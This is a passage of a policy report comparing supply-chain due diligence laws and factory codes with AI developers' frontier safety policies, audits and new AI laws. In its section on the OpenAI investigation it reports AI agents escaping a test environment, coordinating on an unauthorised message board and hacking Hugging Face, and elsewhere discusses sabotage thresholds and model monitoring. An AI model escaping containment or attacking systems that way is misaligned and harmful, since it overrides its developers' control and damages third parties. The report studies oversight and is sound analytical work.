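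The amendment also removed Article 29(1), so no member country has to make companies liable. If national law does make a company liable, victims are entitled to full compensation. Rühl (2026) argues in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* that member countries should impose liability anyway and ensure that victims can pursue their claims in European courts. Without such rules, a claim may again depend on the law of the country where the factory is, as it did in Dortmund.

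Germany's governing coalition agreed in July 2026 to adopt the EU minimum, which would leave about 150 companies under the law, according to *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026). The directive contains a clause meant to stop countries from using it to weaken existing protection, so the plan may face a legal challenge. In November the justice ministry was still working on the liability rules, according to *JETZT* (Otten, 2026), an appeal by the environmental group Robin Wood.

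### Stopping goods at the border

The Chinese region of Xinjiang grows about a fifth of the world's cotton, and the government has put Uyghurs and other minorities there into forced labour programmes. Under the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, customs officers presume that goods involve forced labour if they were made wholly or partly in the region or come from a company on a US government list. Importers can get the goods released only by proving with "clear and convincing" evidence that no forced labour was involved.

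American labour inspectors in the early 1990s needed a court injunction to hold goods back, but under the Xinjiang law customs holds imports while the importer looks for proof that they were made without forced labour. A company can meet a due diligence law by making a reasonable effort, but effort is no defence at the border. The importer also loses the sale at once, instead of risking a fine years later.

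The presumption suits Xinjiang because ordinary inspection is impossible there. In 2020 several auditing firms, including RINA, said they would no longer inspect factories in the region because workers could not speak freely. But an import ban does not directly help or compensate the workers, and a supplier can send its clean cotton to America and sell the rest elsewhere. The EU adopted its own ban on forced-labour goods in 2024, due to apply from December 2027, which should make selling the rest there harder. But the EU ban has no presumption against a whole region, so the authorities will have to prove their case.

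The American list is still growing. In summer 2026 the government added 43 Chinese companies, the largest single expansion so far, according to *US bans imports from 43 more Chinese firms over forced labour* (Singsit, 2026). In October it added three genomics companies over links to forced labour and surveillance, as a notice on Newsroom America shows. The October addition suggests that the list also serves the wider American dispute with China, which makes it easier for Beijing to dismiss the findings as political.

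### Better factories or better paperwork

The French rulings have mostly concerned documents. After a union sued the postal company La Poste over subcontracted workers, a Paris court ordered it in 2023 to improve its map of risks and consult unions on its complaints system, but declined to dictate particular measures. Mongabay's *French court orders TotalEnergies to disclose climate impacts in vigilance plan* (2026) reported that the same court ordered the oil company on 25 June 2026 to revise the climate section of its plan. La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026) reported that the company appealed a month later. Neither order required a supplier to change how it treated anyone, though a better plan may lead to better conditions, and the La Poste ruling gave a union some influence over the company's plan.

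German enforcement has weakened even though the law has not yet changed. The responsible agency has 101 posts in its supply-chain department, but only 83 are filled and only 38 people work on checking supply chains. ZDFheute got these figures from the economics ministry and obtained an internal letter in which the ministry welcomed the transfer of the department's staff to other work. Two people were running all eight of the department's units. The possible fine is very large, but the chance of incurring it has become very small.

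Robin Wood, a campaign group, insists that the German law already works against exploitation. Testing that claim would require data on pay, hours or injuries at the same suppliers before and after 2023, compared with similar suppliers that sell to companies the law does not cover. Counting plans and reports cannot show whether the law reduces exploitation, just as counting audits could not for Nike's code. The Costa Rican study of multinationals' standards is a reason to expect mixed effects if companies do enforce the rules.

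### Who wanted the laws and who did not

Germany's large business associations opposed the law from the start (van Rinsum, 2026, *Pflichten für Unternehmen*). Their strongest argument is that a big company can meet its duty by sending questionnaires to all its suppliers, which leaves small firms doing the paperwork even though the law does not cover them. The EU's new limits on information requests are a response to this problem. But a supplier's burden also depends on how its customers behave, and a brand that paid for the extra work would remove much of the reason for the complaint.

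Businesses were divided, however. The Commission reports that 70% of the businesses that answered its public consultation wanted EU action. The respondents were not a random sample, but the result makes sense because a company that already spends money on its suppliers gains if its competitors have to do the same. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report by the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, concludes that the Commission's closed consultations on the rollback gave too much weight to large corporations and companies with American ties.

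Unions have mostly wanted companies to face more liability. California's union federation filed a brief supporting Kasky, and a union took La Poste to court. Laws have an advantage for unions because, unlike the Accord, they don't depend on brands agreeing to sign.

Governments of exporting countries have objected for different reasons. China denies that there is forced labour in Xinjiang. Qatar, which exports gas to Europe, threatened to stop deliveries if the EU enforced its directive, and in October 2025 it joined the United States in urging European leaders to repeal or rewrite it. Garment suppliers have complained that foreigners set the Accord's rules and local factories pay for them. That complaint applies at least as well to the directive, since Bangladeshi factory owners have no vote in the EU and the directive does not guarantee them a higher price.

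### Did codes delay the laws?

Germany offers the clearest evidence that voluntary schemes can both delay a law and help it pass. In 2016 its government asked companies to check their supply chains but did not require it. The target was for at least half of companies with more than 500 employees to have proper procedures by 2020. When the government surveyed them that year, only 13% to 17% did, and in 2021 parliament passed a law making the checks compulsory. The voluntary scheme probably delayed the law by four or five years. But because it had a target and a deadline, its failure could be measured, and supporters of the law could use the result against companies that still asked for more time.

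Most supplier codes had neither, which made it easier for them to go on for decades without anyone having to declare them a failure. The Commission eventually came close to doing so when it called companies' own progress "slow and uneven" in its case for the directive. Codes also gave lawmakers a model, since brands were already familiar with risk assessments, complaints channels and corrective plans. Kasky could sue Nike only because the company had made promises about its factories.

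The charge that corporate codes take the place of law seems weaker in light of recent events in Europe than it did in the 1990s. Companies that wanted a smaller directive in 2025 could lobby for one openly on grounds of cost and competitiveness, and did not need to argue that a code made the directive unnecessary.

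## How AI developers' safety policies are written, checked and changed

A frontier safety policy states which dangerous capabilities an AI developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had one. Like the early supplier codes, these policies came before any law required them. They deal with rare disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, rather than everyday harms such as bad medical advice.

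### What a policy contains

A capability threshold describes an ability that would call for stronger safeguards if a model had it. The developer tests new models to see how close they are to the threshold, and adds safeguards if they have reached it. Some safeguards stop users from misusing the model, for example by blocking dangerous requests. Others stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

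The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep filters and security at least as strong as today's | Individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
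| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise governments on the likeliest threats | The same for well-funded groups |
| People rely heavily on a model that could plausibly sabotage their work | Publish the model's abilities and tendencies, and how the company monitors it | The model will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
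| Models can replace all of the company's researchers, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and check all critical development work, and attempt ambitious security projects | Neither state-backed users, nor employees, nor the model itself is likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the standard in the right-hand column for known weapons and for sabotage. It makes no such forecast for the other two thresholds, which would involve more powerful models.

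OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level if it makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical level if it creates new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also defines capability levels at which a model would need extra protection.

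Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes a lot of judgement. Anthropic's first policy specified tests in advance. Because good tests change so often, the company has since October 2024 required an argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. In a February 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Outsiders can at least see whether a model has failed a fixed test, although such a test can miss new dangers.

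At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The officer also interprets the policy in unclear cases.

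At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the evidence, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. Google added a section on governance in April 2026, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls that section "thin" and says the framework still relies on internal judgement. None of the three policies gives a government or an independent auditor a veto.

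### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with the two columns above. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It now states that it cannot commit to following the industry column unilaterally.

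It argues that overall risk depends on every developer. If one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, adds that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if rivals did not make similar commitments. That is true, but a promise to pause is most useful when competitors are not pausing, since that is when a company has the strongest reason to continue.

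In two situations, Anthropic still commits to delaying a model that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the danger is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their level of safety. Neither situation looks likely soon, because American developers are, by Anthropic's account, rarely more than a few months apart, and a company seldom has strong evidence about its rivals' internal safeguards.

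In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to use a competitor as an excuse, but OpenAI decides whether they apply.

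The table lists the main changes by date.

| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google | Warns that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Tied to rivals |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allows itself to adjust safeguards after a rival's risky release | Tied to rivals |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking mass manipulation | Looser |
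| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adds reports on how well its safeguards work | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | No longer requires its current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google | Adds harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tests for | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the unconditional promise to pause | Looser, partly tied to rivals |
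| February 2026 | Anthropic | Adds regular public risk reports and safety goals | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Google | Raises security against misuse, including by insiders | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets the trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Guarantees unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all those with regular clearance | Looser |

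Companies have mostly tightened their rules on what they publish and how they review decisions, but loosened their commitments to hold back a model. They have also moved in opposite directions on the same risks. OpenAI dropped manipulation from its list of risks, Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported, and Google added it to its own list five months later. OpenAI's new test was whether a harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

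Some of the looser terms have sensible explanations. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard, it argued that few employees could steal a model's weights, and that the threat it was guarding against came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters. But it made the change only eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. The timing invites the suspicion that it could not have met the original standard.

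A new version can also be clearer and still promise little. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic compared the old and new texts and praised the better structure and the attention to models that might act against their developers inside the company. But the critic objected that the framework did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

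### Do companies keep their promises?

The most detailed study of compliance covers an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. These included testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the 16 companies' own publications for evidence on each.

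The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places. Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero on that commitment.

These scores measure public disclosure, not conduct. A company got a zero if the researchers could not find enough published evidence, even if it was keeping its promise in private. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. Companies have the best excuse for not publishing evidence on security, because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect. The researchers used only information available by 31 December 2024, so the scores predate every change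 in the table above.

The study also cannot show what the commitments achieved, because a company might have tested its models without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they did. This would be an easy improvement, but someone would still have to verify the reports.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, graded seven developers on safety. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The grades reflect what a panel of experts thought companies should do, so a company could keep all its promises and still get a low grade.

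Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance after the first year of its policy. It disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. It may have been right, but because there is no outside party to the agreement, a company can extend a deadline after missing it.

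### Proposals for independent audits

Outsiders need access to private information to check what companies do, rather than what they publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a developer's models, security, internal use of AI and safety decisions. The auditors would verify the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

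The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first level, which is roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors get more private information and look at the whole company. The researchers want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, partly because the technical methods do not exist.

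AI systems change so often that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to lapse automatically once the facts behind it change. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after a major release or a serious incident.

The proposal is also meant to stop developers from choosing an auditor for its leniency. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditing and working for a developer. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal is less specific about who should pay, and calls only for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company under audit. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such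 as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain business from a larger audit market, but they also know better than most people how much access developers usually refuse.

Anthropic's policy adopts parts of this approach. An outside reviewer must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and may publish criticism that reveals no confidential information. But a review is required only if Anthropic concludes that a model has reached the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. The trust can ask for one at other times. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

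In autumn 2026 Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry. If a company cannot easily remove such evaluators, they could see problems that it would leave out of a report.

### The OpenAI investigation and the dismissals

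In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that can carry out a series of actions on a computer by themselves. The agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August, alongside outside research (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

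For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly. Until then, people had thought only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

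Three people made this large correction in six days, which supports the case for giving outsiders access. But they were studying how the agents behaved, a narrower job than auditing OpenAI's safeguards. The copy of the report on Redwood Research's site, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives the period they covered as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could redact the text, although the investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They also came in after the attack, so their work could explain the failure but not prevent it.

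Investigators who visit for a few days depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

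The three researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three worried that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Outsiders cannot judge the case without seeing what the three disclosed and what the rules allowed. Even a justified dismissal may make other employees more cautious with evaluators. A developer could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance what its staff may tell evaluators. Anthropic offers some related protection in its policy, where it promises not to retaliate against employees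 who report violations or to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of this voluntary system into law. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with very large amounts of computing power must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who report catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

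The developer still writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that promises less therefore has a lighter legal duty.

Developers have also separated their legal documents from their voluntary ones. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets the Californian law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. This separation may encourage companies to keep promising more than the law demands, but it could also leave the extra promises unenforceable.

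New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and will face penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation.

The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they develop them. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. The code of practice, published a month earlier, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it, but still has to obey the act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, 3% of turnover would be far more than the American penalties.

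Voluntary policies helped shape all three laws, according to GovAI. Legislators could require what several companies had already agreed to do, which made the rules harder to dismiss as impractical. Drawing on the policies also brought some of their weaknesses into the laws, including each company's freedom to set many of its own thresholds.

California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case is at an early stage. The state may be able to obtain internal records through the court, whereas METR's investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation.

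Washington has been debating whether federal rules should override the state laws, so Congress could still weaken them. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at all leading developers, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

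### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, which is how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

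This shows that a leading developer can hold itself back while its rivals carry on. It is weaker evidence that a written policy can force a developer to do so, because Amodei presented the delay as a higher standard the company had recently chosen, not as a requirement of its policy. A clearer example of a policy affecting conduct came on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. The framework gave OpenAI a category for the danger and a reason to act, but OpenAI still judged for itself which safeguards were enough.

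Outsiders also have trouble verifying a delay. In the comments on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and was about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if they had access to the training schedule and were free to publish their findings.

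Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated a much smaller effect on safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days, though he thought their model slightly underestimated it. Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is paused, and the company can use much of what it learns afterward.

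The forecasters had a higher opinion of another step that Amodei announced. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that a law might start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives estimates of how long such waits would delay three milestones if developers kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress.

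| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The last row comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its similar results are not independent confirmation. All of these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. Both analyses still suggest that the proposed waits would add months at most, while Amodei had hoped that slowing development could provide an extra year or two. During a wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is usually only slightly less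 capable.

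## Where the comparison between factories and AI developers holds and fails

Companies write both supplier codes and frontier safety policies themselves, and critics have suspected that both are ways to avoid laws. But the two also differ, sometimes in ways that favour the AI policies.

Few writers have directly compared factories and AI developers. Clark and Hadfield came close in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), published three years before the first frontier safety policy. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. They cited the supply contracts of Nike, Apple and Walmart as examples of private regulation, and noted that European retailers in Bangladesh had gone further than American ones by accepting arbitration. They expected AI companies to regulate themselves to some extent, but objected that self-regulation lacks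 political accountability.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) used research on factory audits, car inspections and accounting to suggest how outsiders should audit algorithms, such as those that screen job applicants. They thought auditing a large technology platform could be as complex as auditing a large supply chain for human rights abuses. They disagreed with the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who had suggested that audits modelled on corporate responsibility schemes might work better than regulation.

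The closest parallel to the factory codes concerns the treatment of outsourced AI workers, whereas frontier safety policies deal with other dangers. Teerakowitkajorn (2025), in *AI Labor in Asia*, compares "responsible AI" with the old factory codes on behalf of people in India and the Philippines who label data and moderate content. They work for outsourcing firms, so the lessons from factories apply to them almost unchanged. Teerakowitkajorn warns that naming and shaming companies can help those companies delay action and push workers' own organisations aside.

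None of these authors compares a frontier safety policy with a supplier code term by term, so most of the comparison below is this report's own inference from the two records.

### A rule that binds its author

A brand writes a supplier code for other companies, while a developer writes a safety policy for itself. The developer trains the model, controls the release and employs the people who build the safeguards, so its policy should be easier to carry out than a supplier code.

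Some evidence of this comes from inside Anthropic. An employee who helped rewrite its policy credits the earlier version with getting many departments to cooperate on filters against chemical and biological misuse, and doubts that the filters would otherwise have become as strong. But the next level of security was so far out of reach that the policy created little urgency to prepare for it. Gap's threat to stop buying may likewise have done little to motivate factories far below the pass mark.

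But direct control doesn't make a company want to comply. Russell Athletic owned its Honduran factories and still violated the university codes. A developer can also change its own policy, as Anthropic did at least four times between September 2023 and February 2026. Brands can amend their codes too, but they have less reason to soften them because suppliers bear most of the cost of compliance. A developer bears that cost itself, so it is most tempted to weaken its policy when compliance becomes expensive.

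In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust. Its defenders reply that nobody can predict years ahead which commitments will reduce risk, and that a bad commitment wastes effort. This is a good defence of changing a test or a filter, but a weaker one of changing who makes the decision or what the company must publish, since those rules depend less on the technology.

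A strict policy can also discourage a developer from admitting that the policy applies. GovAI describes how Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A supplier that could lose orders over a failed audit has a similar reason to hide violations, but somebody else usually carries out the audit, whereas developers do much of their own testing. A safety policy is therefore easier than a supplier code for a willing company to carry out, but also easier to evade.

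### Who can see a violation

Garment workers know when an exit is locked or their pay is short. They may be afraid to complain, but an investigator who earns their trust can learn a lot from them. For this reason, the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* still combines inspections with a complaints system.

Most people whom a dangerous AI model could harm know nothing about how the developer tested it. Users can report some failures, such as biased decisions, and Raji and colleagues recommend a national system for collecting these reports. They cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. But they point out that outside reports work best when the people making them have good information, and there may be no complaints before a rare disaster happens.

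An AI developer's employees are the closest witnesses to a violation. They are usually much better paid than garment workers and can find another job more easily. But they are not its victims, and confidentiality rules may prevent them from describing it.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 illustrates how outsiders depend on insiders who are willing to talk when judging whether a company might retreat from a safety commitment. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that the three feared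 OpenAI would retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denied.

Allowing employees to raise safety concerns may not be enough to make them do so. Brundage and colleagues cite the case of Boeing, where some employees certified aircraft parts on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39% reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had a regulator and decades of established safety practice, so AI developers can't safely assume that their staff will speak up. Because it has so few witnesses, an AI developer's safety policy is less likely to work than a supplier code unless the law protects those witnesses well.

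### What an inspector can measure

The Accord's engineers could compare a fire door with a building code, and an auditor can compare genuine payroll records with the minimum wage. AI evaluators don't have comparable standards. Brundage and colleagues report that organisations disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability, and that the criteria for passing a test are often unstated. Even a good test shows only the worst behaviour the testers found, and the model may be capable of worse.

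Evaluators are also short of time and staff. Those with early access to a model usually have days or a few weeks to test it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI in January 2026.

Factory audits were worst at detecting abuses that left no physical trace, such as harassment and union-busting, but researchers could survey workers to find out how much the auditors had missed. An AI developer's weak policy for preventing a disaster that has never happened can look successful for years, because there are no victims to survey.

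AI testing has one advantage over factory inspection: evaluators can run the same test on a model thousands of times and repeat it if anyone disputes the result, whereas inspectors can't rerun a day in a garment factory. Developers reduce this advantage when they alter a model during testing without telling the evaluators, a practical problem that Brundage and colleagues report.

Outsiders can already check some of an AI developer's promises, such as whether it ran the tests it said it would and published the results on time. Auditors also have mature methods for checking ordinary computer security. But the main promise, that a model is safe enough to build or release, is much harder to enforce than a fire code.

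### A few developers instead of thousands of factories

Nike had hundreds of suppliers, and the Fair Labor Association inspected only a small share of them each year. METR counted only twelve developers with frontier safety policies, so a modest organisation could keep inspectors at all of them throughout the year. This is probably the greatest practical advantage AI policies have over supplier codes. Brundage and colleagues note that even a small levy on the industry could pay for far more auditing.

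Because there are so few AI developers to inspect, each one matters more to an inspector's income. The Fair Labor Association's old limit was less than a quarter of revenue from any one company. An AI evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from developers would need at least five clients to meet that limit. With five, losing one could still reduce its income by a fifth.

The small number of AI developers also weakens the threat of losing business. More than 200 Accord brands could together stop buying from a dangerous factory, but an AI developer sells to millions of customers who have few equally good alternatives. Governments could apply pressure through their own purchases. Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits of the AI systems they buy, much as universities put labour terms into clothing licences.

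Supervision of a small group works only if it includes every developer that matters. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. A scheme limited to American companies would give them reason to complain about their rivals.

### The price of keeping a promise

A 25% raise for factory workers would have added only about 90 cents to the cost of a pair of Nike shoes in 1998. But keeping a safety promise may slow an AI developer down, and a delay of a few months can matter a great deal when rivals are only a few months behind.

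Campaigns for farm animals show how much the cost of complying matters. According to a funder of these campaigns, 88% of the companies that had promised to stop using eggs from caged hens by the end of 2022 had done so. Some people concerned about AI safety have proposed putting similar pressure on AI developers. A former animal-welfare campaigner objected that a food company pays a known premium for one ingredient, while a developer that falls behind could lose an almost unlimited amount. The reply was that a close race also makes developers more vulnerable, because they could lose their lead after even a small disruption.

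The reply is right that campaigners could hurt a developer. But if they threaten to delay its work unless it agrees to a delay, the company has little reason to agree. They are more likely to win smaller concessions, such as publishing test results or giving evaluators access. The history of fair trade suggests a further risk, since large companies' involvement seems to have weakened its standards and encouraged rival labels with lower ones.

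Fines do not remove a developer's incentive to hurry. California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest developer its law covers, and the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. These comparisons are rough, because delaying a model costs a company only part of its revenue and one episode can involve several violations. A factory caught underpaying its workers can repay them, but a developer cannot give back a lead it gained by hurrying. A fine therefore deters a developer only if the expected penalty exceeds everything it gains by going ahead.

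*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) offers a more hopeful comparison with aviation and nuclear power, where voluntary industry groups have helped improve safety. An accident at one airline or power station can damage the whole industry, so companies have a reason to watch each other. AI developers share some of this incentive, since a disaster caused by one could turn the public against all of them.

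An airline gains little by being first to fly an unsafe aircraft, while an AI developer may gain a lot by being first to release a powerful model. Aviation also has strict laws behind its voluntary schemes. Brundage and colleagues list advance approval of new designs, compulsory accident reports and, in some cases, criminal charges. Because a cautious AI developer may fall behind its competitors, its policy is less likely to survive without similar legal support.

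### Stronger governments with limited expertise

The best defence of supplier codes was that some governments could not or would not inspect the factories in their countries. Most leading AI developers are in the United States, which has working courts and agencies, and they also sell in Europe, which already regulates them. These governments are better placed to back up a developer's policy than many governments were to back up a supplier code, so developers cannot justify relying on their own policies by pointing to a weak state.

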